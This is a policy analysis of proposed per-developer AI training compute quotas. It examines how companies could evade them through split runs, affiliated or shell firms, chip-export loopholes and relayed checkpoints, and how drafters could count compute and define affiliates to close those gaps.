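# Evading per-developer compute quotas through split runs, affiliates and distributed training

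## What a per-developer compute quota limits, and when splitting pays

A per-developer compute quota limits how much computing a licensed artificial intelligence (AI) developer may use to train models in a set period, such as a year. It is a form of compute governance, the branch of AI policy that regulates chips and data centres because software is hard to track. As of December 2026, no government appears to have adopted such a quota, though similar proposals multiplied during the year. All of them face a problem also seen with fishing quotas and emissions permits, which is that a firm may get two allotments by registering as two firms or splitting one job in two. Whether this works depends on what the regulator counts, which in turn depends on what training involves.

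### Training compute and why regulators count it

A current AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. To find good values for the weights, the developer trains the model. Training starts with random weights. The developer runs examples through the model, measures how wrong the outputs are, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this cycle a great many times. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model or continue training it.

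Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with two trillion weights on 42 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5×10^26 FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled; in that analogy, a chip's FLOP per second is the car's speed. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, peaks at 989 trillion operations per second. If it averages 40% of that in practice, which is an ordinary assumption, 10^26 FLOP keeps about 8,000 such chips busy for a year.

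Thousands of chips have to share the training work, and data-parallel training is a standard way to divide it. Each group of chips holds its own copy of the weights and computes an update from its own slice of the data. The groups then average their updates and all apply the result, which keeps the copies identical. Training is therefore already divided into pieces even when no one is trying to evade a quota, and the constant averaging makes those pieces one run. If the groups average rarely, or only once at the end, their copies diverge and each operation tends to improve the model less.

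That loss is the reason for a second measure, equivalent compute, which is the compute an ordinary single-site run would need to produce a model of the same quality. Suppose five groups spend 10^26 FLOP each and end up with a model no better than an ordinary run of 3×10^26 FLOP would produce. A regulator metering their compute would record 5×10^26 FLOP, but the equivalent compute, which is what the developer cares about, is 3×10^26 FLOP, an efficiency of 60%.

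Regulators count compute partly because it correlates with performance. The Institute for Law & AI article describes a fairly smooth relation between training compute and a model's error, and a less regular one between compute and what the model can do in practice. Compute also has physical advantages. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists four: big training runs are detectable, the owner of a chip can exclude others from it, the quantity is measurable, and very few companies make the chips. Data, algorithms and finished models have none of these properties to the same degree. Regulators also have no good alternative yet. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would rather limit what a model can do, but say nobody can confidently predict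 this before training.

Compute is still a proxy for ability, and it becomes less reliable over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. According to the Institute for Law & AI article, there is also no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage, leaving out test runs and later fine-tuning. This ambiguity matters for a threshold mainly when a model is near it, but it matters for a quota at any level of use, because operations outside the definition don't count against it.

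### Quotas, thresholds, bans and industry caps

A reporting threshold attaches duties to a model once its training compute passes a set figure. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as one "with systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra obligations. The developer may still train as many such models as it likes. The Institute for Law & AI article defends thresholds as a filter for identifying which models regulators should examine more closely.

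A ban on training runs above a fixed size limits the size of each run but not the number of runs. If the threshold is 10^26, a developer can legally do ten runs of 9×10^25. An industry-wide cap sets one total for all developers, which the regulator must then divide among them by auction, past use or some other method.

A per-developer quota adds up the compute that one licensee uses for training during the period and stops the licensee when the sum reaches the ceiling. It doesn't cap the industry's total, which rises with every new licensee. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes a similar problem in emissions policy. Cap-and-trade fixes the number of allowances, whereas a credit programme gives credits to every new firm that stays below a baseline, so total emissions can grow with the number of firms. Because a per-developer quota lets total compute grow in the same way,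 its effect depends heavily on who counts as a separate developer.

The example from here on is a quota of 10^26 FLOP per licensee per year and a developer that wants a model worth 5×10^26 FLOP in equivalent compute. Neither figure comes from a law. The quota allows the developer to train continuously on about 8,000 H100s for the year, but it would like to use 40,000.

### What exists in December 2026

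Legal rules that mention training compute use it to trigger duties. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it, and California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have started from the same figure. Among treaty proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists suggested limits from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) catalogues the enforcement policies of eight proposed agreements. The catalogue includes licensing of developers or users (in two of the eight), prior approval of training runs and caps on chip production, but no compute allowance per developer.

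The current bills in the United States Congress rely on tools other than quotas. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three: the SAFE AI Act draft, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would also require a licence before release. The Ban Superintelligence Act goes further. As Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, it would require laboratories to get permission to work on "advanced" AI, with a threshold that a new department could change. Such licensing would identify the developers a quota could apply to, but it doesn't set how much compute each may use.

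The politics are also unsettled. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Trump rejected a slowdown of frontier development in September 2026 because America must stay ahead of China. Two months later, Leicht (2026) found in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that the idea of "pacing" AI was popular in Washington and San Francisco, but complained that no one knew what it would mean in practice.

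*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, probably gives the most specific answer so far to what a per-developer quota would limit. Each company would log every job on its chips in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour, adjusted for the type of chip). It would sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. Capabilities research means any work that makes models more capable, including training, experiments, data generation and the company's own use of models to support these. The proposal would cap the share of GPU-hours spent on capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay to the "intelligence explosion", the very fast progress they expect once AI automates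 AI research. In one of their examples, a company's share for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, while its share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

This quota limits the proportion of each developer's compute that can go to capabilities research, so a company that doubles its stock of chips can also double the compute it uses for that research. The website edition of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) singles out two loopholes as particularly worrying: compute missing from the company's own records, and capabilities work filed under another heading. Dean and Larsen point out that both can happen without anyone telling an explicit lie. They argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat.

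*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, sets out four options. One is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers. Another requires each company to spend at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose code and results it must publish, which leaves at most 5% for capabilities. (The authors assume in their modelling that the safety research also advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would.) A third restricts AI research to models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine, and a fourth caps each company's risk as estimated by outside assessors. Only the pause and the minimum shares resemble a quota, and they limit compute for capabilities indirectly, by reserving compute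 for other uses.

A percentage cap of any size depends on a complete inventory of the company's chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) uses a 10% cap as an example and argues that nearly any limit on the inputs to AI research fails if a company can do the forbidden work on chips that auditors don't know about.

Two other proposals resemble a per-developer quota. Bornstein and Bedi would give each large AI company a yearly, tradable allowance, but only for running models. They exclude training because they fear a cap on development would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends a hard cap on the compute that AI companies use for internal research, with a progressive tax below the cap.

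The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prohibits any training run of more than 10^24 FLOP. Further training of an existing model may not exceed 10^23 FLOP, and any run above 10^22 needs advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who then monitor it. The 10^24 limit is deliberately below current practice. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3×10^24 FLOP. Chips can do more operations per second at lower precision, so to close that loophole the treaty counts either the raw number of operations or the equivalent at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher.

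The treaty is less explicit about divided work. It defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", and neither the definitions nor the article on training has a clause that adds separate runs together. An inspector could still argue that two halves of one project are one process. Much of the limit on splitting comes from the approval rule, because inspectors review pieces between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and can refuse them. To avoid this review entirely, a developer would have to cut 10^24 FLOP of training into more than a hundred pieces, and would then face the treaty's separate rule on unregistered chip clusters.

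### When splitting pays

Call the quota Q and the number of licensed firms under one owner n. If the regulator treats each firm as a stranger to the others, the owner may use

n × Q.

Five firms give the developer in the example its 5×10^26 FLOP. But these are operations on the meter, and the developer wants quality. With an efficiency of e, the equivalent compute is e × n × Q, so a target of D requires

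n ≥ D / (e × Q).

At full efficiency that means five firms, at 60% nine, and at 20% twenty-five. If e falls below 1/n, the group trains a worse model than one of its firms could have trained alone. The efficiency of each method of dividing the work therefore matters as much to a regulator as the law on corporate groups.

Even a technically sound split has to earn back its cost. Let V(x) be the value to the owner of a model with equivalent compute x, p the price of one FLOP, F the cost of setting up and licensing one more firm, r the chance that the regulator undoes the scheme, and L the loss if that happens. Splitting pays when

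V(e × n × Q) − V(Q) > (n − 1) × (p × Q + F) + r × L.

The terms interact in a way that favours the regulator. Suppose that each extra firm carries an independent 5% chance of exposure, an invented figure. Four extra firms then give a combined risk of about 19%, and the eight that a 60% efficiency requires give about 34%. A clumsy method of splitting is expensive in compute and needs more firms, any one of which may give the scheme away. An attribution rule, which charges one firm's use to another firm linked to it, attacks the other side of the inequality: it leaves the owner with Q however many firms it registers. (Which links count is a question of affiliate definitions, and export law has the most developed ones.)

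Instead of splitting a run across five firms, the owner could wait. A yearly quota renews, so a single firm can put 10^26 FLOP into a model this year, another 10^26 next year, and reach 5×10^26 in the fifth, unless the regulator also limits the total per model. Better algorithms shorten the wait. At the slow end of Barnett's range, a threefold gain per year, it takes about eighteen months before 10^26 FLOP can do what 5×10^26 did at the start. At the fast end it takes less than five months. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which also raises the idea of a compute budget that resets at intervals, finds that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Splitting the run therefore mostly saves time, which may matter a great deal in a race among developers. If licensees could save unused quota, as Bornstein and Bedi allow for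 their allowances, a firm that used none of its quota for four years could do the full-size run in the fifth, without affiliates.

If the regulator instead sets a fixed total T for the industry, splitting does not increase T. If shares are allotted by past use, splitting doesn't help the owner either, because the shares of the parts sum to the share of the whole. If each licensee gets an equal share, an owner who splits takes compute from its rivals. Suppose there are ten licensees and a total of 10^27, so that each has 10^26. If one of them divides into five, there are fourteen licensees, and its owner holds 5/14 of the total, or about 3.6×10^26. Each rival that has not split drops to about 7×10^25. Tradable shares usually come with a limit on how much one holder may own, and splitting then serves only to evade that limit. An owner with n firms can hold n times the limit, which defeats the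 rule on concentration but leaves T unchanged.

Under a percentage cap such as Larsen and Dean's, let K be all the compute that the linked firms have and s the permitted share. If the rule covers every firm, the separate allowances add up to s × K, exactly what one merged firm would get. The gain appears when part of the group lies outside the rule, because it is abroad, say, or too small to qualify. Move an amount M there and the group may spend

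s × (K − M) + M

on capabilities research. With a 15% cap, a group that shifts a fifth of its compute out of reach goes from 15% to 32% of the total, more than double. Growth works too, without any evasion. A developer can raise its ceiling by buying a firm whose chips mostly serve customers. In the example, a company whose machines perform about 3.3×10^27 FLOP a year could put 5×10^26 of that into capabilities research and stay within 15%.

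Size thresholds are the easiest limits to evade by splitting. A developer can keep a project of C operations under a threshold of S by dividing it into more than C/S equal runs, and doesn't need a second firm to do it. If runs above 10^26 operations are banned, six runs of about 8.3×10^25 provide the 5×10^26 that the developer wanted, and the regulator counts none of it against a quota. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes the same weakness in caps built into individual chips, since a large run cut into small tasks may never trigger them. Splitting again loses efficiency, because six small models do not add up to a large one unless someone can combine them. Where crossing the threshold only triggers a report, the developer also gains little by staying below it, and a small loss of quality may outweigh that gain.

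A progressive tax on compute also rewards splitting, though less than a quota does. Because its rate rises with the amount used, two firms that each use half the compute pay less in total than one firm that uses all of it. The regulator therefore needs the same rule about linked firms as it would under a quota.

### Structuring, concealment and ordinary collaboration

Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, define compute structuring as splitting or modifying workloads "for the purpose of avoiding regulation". A court can naturally ask about purpose, but purpose is hard to put in a formula because the same log entries can come from deliberate evasion, a sensible engineering decision or a joint project.

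Some structuring is lawful. An owner who openly licenses five firms under a statute with no attribution rule breaks no law, and neither does a developer who spreads a run over five calendar years. If the legislature dislikes the result, the remedy is to amend the rule. Concealment means making a false declaration or omitting a required one, for example by not disclosing a parent company, leaving chips out of the inventory, or logging a training job as customer service. It is an offence under any sensible version of the quota, however the regulator counts compute, and the remedies are audits, whistleblower protection and penalties.

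Collaboration between independent laboratories is harder to judge. Three laboratories with no common owner, each with its own licence, might openly pool their quotas to train one public model with 3×10^26 FLOP, perhaps only because each holds data that the others lack. The model would use three times as much compute as any licensee may use alone. If the quota exists to keep any one company from pulling ahead, this is harmless and perhaps even welcome. But if it exists because models above a certain size are dangerous, the laboratories would have done what it was meant to prevent, even though they acted in good faith.

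A drafter therefore has to decide what the quota is meant to limit before choosing the rule. An aggregation rule that sums all the compute behind one model would cover the three laboratories as well as developers who split their work to evade the quota, so it will need exemptions if the aim is only to limit companies. A rule that depends on why a developer divided its work would leave the laboratories out, but someone would have to prove the reason, often from records that the developer wrote.

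## Affiliated and shell companies: US limits on AI chip exports

Any rule that counts one firm's computing as another's has to define when the two firms are linked. American export law has several such definitions, and the government has applied them to AI chips, so there is some evidence of how well they work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge, wrote the closest thing so far to a quota on AI compute per buyer in January 2025. It has been suspending and replacing its rules on linked companies ever since.

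### Caps by country and by company

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS explained that earlier controls kept even small numbers of advanced chips from China and similar destinations, while the new rule targeted quantities large enough to train the most advanced models, wherever they were shipped. The United States and 18 allies could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo, plus Macau, could expect a refusal. All other countries, including Switzerland and Yemen, could buy within limits.

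BIS set the limits in "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) calculates the TPP of Nvidia's H100 as 1,978.9 × 8, or about 15,831. (The speed of 989 trillion used earlier is for 16-bit numbers; the chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers.) Because TPP measures speed and a training quota counts operations, 8,000 H100s would take a year to use up the example quota but would reach a cap set at the TPP of 8,000 H100s on the day they were delivered.

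Each country in the middle group got a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. A government that gave the United States security assurances could get up to double. BIS would add up the chips it licensed for each country and refuse further applications once the country reached its limit. A single project with all 49,900 chips could do roughly 6×10^26 FLOP of training a year.

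Cloud companies and data-centre operators could apply for validated end user status, which had its own limits, separate from the country total. A company from a middle-group country could hold about 40,000 H100s in a given country at the start of 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose these figures to keep each company's cluster about 12 months behind the size that the most advanced models would need. A company from the United States or an allied country could place at most 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and at most 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep half of their AI computing power in the United States. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), a paper from the research firm Rhodium Group, pointed out that a country could get around its own total by partnering with an approved cloud company.

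For a quota, the rule's definition of a company matters most. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive copy of the regulation, shows that BIS calculated the 25% and 7% shares over chips owned by a company "and all its subsidiary and parent entities". That phrase omits sister companies, which share a parent, although the regulation's exception for chip manufacturing covers a firm's parents, its subsidiaries and "other subsidiaries of the same parent". The table of amounts for middle-group companies does not mention linked firms, and BIS expected several approved companies to operate in one country, each with the full amount.

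Two sister companies could therefore have applied for two allotments. Four government departments reviewed the applications, which covered each applicant's ownership, customers and foreign ties, and BIS relied on officials to notice splits that the quota calculation would have allowed. That may work for a few dozen large applicants, but it would be much harder where anyone can buy without applying.

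### The exception for small orders

Buyers in the middle group could also make small purchases without a licence. BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* allowed exports of up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient per calendar year. At 15,831 TPP each, that is 1,699 H100s. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the same number. The allowance covers fewer than 500 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. These purchases did not count toward the country total.

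An allowance of that size is harmless if only one buyer uses it, because a full year of training on 1,699 H100s comes to about 2×10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the example quota. But thirty buyers could bring in more chips in one year than the country's entire three-year allocation, and because the allowance renewed every January, ten buyers could do the same between 2025 and 2027. The developer in the running example, who wants 40,000 H100s, would need 24 recipients. Splitting the purchase would be much easier than splitting the run, since the developer would lose nothing in model quality if it could bring the chips together in one data centre afterwards.

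Patel and colleagues, of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, described the exception under the heading "The Loophole". They thought that smugglers who already moved chips in small batches might continue to do so, though with more of a paper trail. They also expected the government to be outwitted again, because the Chinese technology company Huawei had used a complicated web of shell companies to buy other restricted goods.

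BIS wrote several safeguards into the exception. It counted all shipments to a recipient together, regardless of which exporters sold them or how many intermediaries handled them. Sales had to go directly to the recipient, so distributors could not use the exception, and it did not cover transfers of chips within a country. Before the sale, the recipient had to certify that it had not used up its allowance, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days. Exporters also had to give notice before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, and recipients had to report reaching their annual limit.

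These rules don't stop a buyer with 24 subsidiaries if each subsidiary counts as a separate recipient. The published document contradicts itself on whether it does. In the explanatory preamble, BIS defines the recipient as "the entity that has ownership over the items", which would give 24 subsidiaries 24 allowances. In the regulation, the recipient is the "ultimate parent entity that has ultimate ownership", so the whole group gets one. Because the regulation is the part with legal force, the limit is probably one allowance per group.

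Even the stricter wording leaves gaps for a drafter to fix. The certificate has no space for an ownership chart, so BIS would have had to learn from another source that two recipients shared a parent. The section leaves unclear whether a private individual who owns five firms directly is a "parent entity". It also lets a recipient based in an allied country count the chips it buys against the allowance of whichever firm will operate them. This is convenient for companies that lease out their chips, but BIS must then check the operators' ownership as well as the buyer's.

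### Subsidiaries, shell companies and rented chips

The safeguards were never tested. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply it in the meantime. The formal repeal took another eighteen months. Until then the text remained in the regulations, and companies could not be sure which parts of it restated older duties that still applied.

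One of those older duties concerned the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Asia Times describes how Chinese technology companies bought high-end Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia after the announcement. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any firm whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or Macau, wherever the firm itself is, and said this had been the law since November 2023. The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* quotes Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, calling it "a HUGE problem" that these subsidiaries had been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. Tom's Hardware carried an estimate that they had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips this way.

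That number is a claim in a news report, not a count from customs records, so it should be treated as a rough guess. If it is roughly right, the subsidiaries bought more than the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed two countries in three years. The buyers apparently didn't need to hide much, since a Malaysian subsidiary of a well-known Chinese company is easy to identify. The attribution rule existed, but it failed because the government had publicly stopped enforcing the regulation that contained it.

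The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of US export controls. A die is the bare piece of silicon, and a finished AI processor contains one or more. Huawei kept its stockpile, while the US government, by IFP's account, was assessing a $1 billion fine on TSMC in 2025. IFP says the government also introduced a rule that year requiring manufacturers to check more carefully who is ordering.

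The affair came to light in 2024, after engineers took apart a Huawei processor and found TSMC's silicon inside. A regulator enforcing a training quota could not count on a similar discovery, because the owner of the chips used to train a model can't be identified from the finished model. The regulator would have to look for orders, payments and company records that lead back to the same owner.

In November 2026 BIS issued a rule aimed at firms that rent chips instead of buying them. BIS (2026) said it wanted to prevent companies from getting around the export limits through remote computing in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate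 parent is headquartered, in China or another embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s, or roughly 10^25 FLOP in a year of training. The rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until January 2027.

The 12 million TPP threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The rule is fairly well designed, because it groups machines by how they work together, regardless of how the operator has divided them on paper. But the total covers only one supplier's sites. On Morrison Foerster's description, a customer that rents 700 H100s from each of several unconnected suppliers would stay below the threshold at every one. A quota on the customer's own training would have to add up its use across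 all suppliers, so each supplier would need to know who the customer's parent company is.

### How the 50% rule adds up ownership

The ultimate-parent test depends on which company heads a group. BIS has also tried a test based purely on shareholdings, for its Entity List, which names foreign companies that exporters may supply only under a licence. Previously, a listed company could buy through a subsidiary that was not on the list. In September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to foreign firms at least 50% owned by listed companies. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the ownership can be direct or indirect, and the stake can belong to one listed company or be the combined holdings of several.

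Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risk, gives the example of a firm owned 25% by one listed company and 25% by another. The total is 50%, so the restrictions apply, even if the two owners are unconnected. For a chain of firms, the calculation starts afresh at each level. In Kharon's example, listed companies A and B own 35% and 15% of firm C, which adds up to 50%, so C counts as restricted. If C owns 50% of firm D, then D is restricted too.

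The method is simple to apply but can give odd results. If we multiply the shares along the chain, A and B together have only a quarter interest in D (half of a half). Now suppose A owns 49% of another firm, E, in which no other listed company has shares, and E owns all of firm F. A's interest in F is 49%, nearly twice A and B's combined interest in D. But neither E nor F is restricted, because A's share of E is one point short of 50% and the calculation stops there.

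A holding of 49% escapes because the rule is based on ownership, not control. A listed company might appoint E's managers, provide all its money and buy its entire output without bringing E under the rule. BIS was aware of this, and treats a significant minority stake as a warning sign that the exporter must investigate. An exporter who knows that a listed company owns part of a buyer must find out how much, or apply for a licence if it can't. This licence requirement would be useful in a quota because it makes unclear ownership a problem for the firms instead of the regulator.

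The rule also extends restrictions only downward, from a listed company to the firms it owns. They don't reach its parent, or its sister companies unless the parent is listed too. This is defensible for a blacklist, but a quota with the same structure would miss the most obvious split, in which a holding company that trains no models itself sets up five subsidiaries and gets a licence for each.

There is little evidence of how the Affiliates Rule works in practice, because it was in force for only six weeks. The United States suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that China suspended its new export controls on rare earths in return. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), filed four days before the suspension was due to end, moved the end date to 10 January 2027. Kharon connects the extension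 to talks on a broader trade deal with China. A domestic quota would be less exposed to such bargaining, though a quota agreed between governments might not be.

### Affiliates in AI safety laws

American AI laws already contain a control test. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. The phrase "under common control" covers the sister companies that the Affiliates Rule misses. The law uses this definition to measure revenue, and has separate wording for counting a model's compute. A developer of frontier models counts as large, and has more duties, if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows the California law closely and has the same revenue threshold.

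SB 53 sets no ownership percentage and leaves "control" undefined. A court might well borrow the definition from US securities regulation, which is the power to direct a company's management and policies through voting shares, contract or other means. The vagueness matters little in a reporting law, because wrongly treating an investor as an affiliate only adds some revenue to a company that had probably passed $500 million anyway. Under a quota, the same mistake would make two independent developers share one allotment. The FRONTIER Act and the other federal bills of 2026 don't ration compute either, so a drafter adding a quota to one of them would have to revisit whatever definition of affiliate it uses.

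### Three tests on OpenAI and Anthropic

The choice of test matters for the leading American developers because some have taken large investments from companies that train their own models. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board, held about 26%. Google owned 14% of Anthropic, with no votes and no board seat, according to court filings made public in early 2025. Google's parent company owns all of Google DeepMind.

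| Pair | Holding | 50% ownership | 25% ownership | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Google DeepMind | 100%, same group | Linked | Linked | Linked |
| OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI | 26%, appoints the board | Separate | Linked | Linked |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 27% | Separate | Linked | Probably separate |
| Google and Anthropic | 14%, no votes | Separate | Separate | Probably separate |

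A 50% rule links none of the rival developers. It also does not link OpenAI to the foundation that appoints its board. This makes no difference now, because the foundation does not train models, but if it set up a second laboratory and kept a 26% stake, each laboratory would get its own quota.

A 25% rule would catch that arrangement, but it would also make Microsoft and OpenAI share 10^26 FLOP a year, even though Microsoft trains its own models and competes with OpenAI for customers. Microsoft would have to give up its own training whenever OpenAI used the full allotment, and a 27% shareholder has no obvious power to tell OpenAI to stop. A funding round could also double the compute the two companies may use, which seems wrong. If OpenAI issued new shares equal to 8% of those that exist and Microsoft bought none, Microsoft's stake would fall from 27% to 25%, and any further dilution would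 give each company its own quota. OpenAI has raised a lot of money since October 2025, so this may already have happened.

Lower thresholds quickly become unworkable. At 10%, the threshold one American fishery uses, Google and Anthropic would share a quota. At 5%, the big technology companies would be linked to one another through the large index-fund managers, which routinely hold more than that in each company but have no part in deciding what it trains. A rule that counted any shareholding would link OpenAI to Anthropic, because Microsoft, an OpenAI shareholder, agreed in November 2025 to invest in Anthropic.

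The control test gives the most sensible answers in the table, but two of them are uncertain. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and has sold it a great deal of computing. Google supplies Anthropic with chips and cloud services. If control "by contract" includes the power to cut off a developer's computers, both pairs might count as linked, along with many other developers and their cloud providers. A drafter can narrow the test by asking who decides what the firm trains, who pays for the computing used for training, and who receives the weights. Microsoft's licence would still raise the question of who receives the weights, so the law should probably require a link on more than one of these points.

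If the developer in the running example sets up four wholly owned firms, the group gets a single quota of 10^26 FLOP under any of the three tests, provided that the test also covers firms that share a parent. If the developer owns only 49% of each new firm and friendly investors own the rest, the group gets 5×10^26 FLOP under a 50% rule but 10^26 under a 25% rule. The developer could then get 5×10^26 under the 25% rule too by reducing its stakes to 24%.

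Selling most of a firm would normally be an expensive way to avoid a rule, because the buyers get most of the profits. But a developer evading a compute quota may not care about the profits. It needs a set of model weights from each firm, which it can obtain by contract however little of the firm it owns, and it can pay the friendly investors a fee. This is the main reason an ownership percentage is a weaker test for a compute quota than for, say, a limit on how much of a market one investor may own.

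Counting a firm's training against its owners' quotas in proportion to their stakes would at least remove the abrupt threshold at 50%. A developer with 49% of a firm would have 49% of that firm's training counted against its own quota. If it held 49% of four firms, the group could use at most 10^26 ÷ 0.49, or about 2×10^26 FLOP, and only if the developer did no training itself. But stakes of 24% would raise the total to about 4×10^26 FLOP, so the method limits splitting without preventing it. It would also count about a quarter of OpenAI's training against Microsoft's quota, which is less harsh than merging their quotas but still penalises an investor for something it can't control.

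A combination of these rules would probably work better than any one alone. Firms with the same majority owner would automatically share a quota. A stake of 25% or more would create a presumption of control, which the firms could rebut by showing that they make their training decisions separately and do not exchange weights. Below 25%, the regulator would have to prove control. Microsoft and OpenAI would have to produce some documents and might have to restrict what they share. The developer with four firms at 49% would have to explain why all of them train parts of the same model. If its stakes were 24%, the regulator would have to rely on contracts and invoices that the firms have every reason to keep vague. The three independent laboratories that pool their quotas for one public model would pass every version of the test, since they have no common owner and none controls the others.

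## Handing a partly trained model to another firm: the counting rules in California and the EU

A rule on affiliates does not cover firms with no common owner that train the same model one after another. The first firm trains until it reaches its quota, then passes the weights to a second firm, which continues the training. This gets around the quota unless the law counts the first firm's compute toward the second firm's quota. California and the European Union both have rules on compute used to train a model before the current developer received it, but neither wrote them for a quota.

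### What a relay costs

Developers already save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at intervals during training, and after a hardware failure they load the latest one and continue. A second firm can continue from the first firm's checkpoint in the same way. It needs the weights, some running averages that the training software keeps for each weight, and a record of which data the model has already been trained on. The second firm then performs the same operations that the first would have performed, so efficiency should be close to 100%, and five firms are enough for the developer in the running example to reach 5×10^26 FLOP. However, developers usually shrink the updates towards the end of a run, so a firm that picks up a finished model may lose a little progress when it enlarges them again.

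The main drawback is delay, because only one firm can train the model at a time. With 8,000 H100s each, five firms would need five years, which is no faster than one firm waiting for its quota to renew. With 40,000 H100s each, each firm's turn takes about 73 days and the whole run finishes in a year. The five firms could even rent the same data centre in turn, so the weights would never leave the building.

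### California's clause

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes "the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". When one company does all the work, it clearly can't stop at 10^26 operations and leave the rest out of the count by calling it fine-tuning.

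The clause is much less clear when the preceding model came from another firm. "The original training run" could mean the run that produced that model, whoever carried it out, because the clause doesn't say whose run it must be or require the preceding model to be the developer's own. On this reading, if the first firm trained a model with 10^26 operations, the second firm has a frontier model as soon as it adds one more operation.

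On a narrower reading, "the developer" applies to the whole sentence, so each firm counts only its own work. Five firms could then each use exactly 10^26 operations without crossing the threshold, which is "greater than" 10^26.

The most literal reading falls between these two and gives an odd result. If "the developer applies" restricts only the modifications, the fifth firm counts the first firm's original run and its own training, but not the training done by the three firms in between. Firms in a relay could exploit this by keeping the original run small. If the first firm used only 10^25 operations and each later firm added 9×10^25, each later firm's count would be exactly 10^26, but the seventh firm's model would have been trained with 5.5×10^26 in total.

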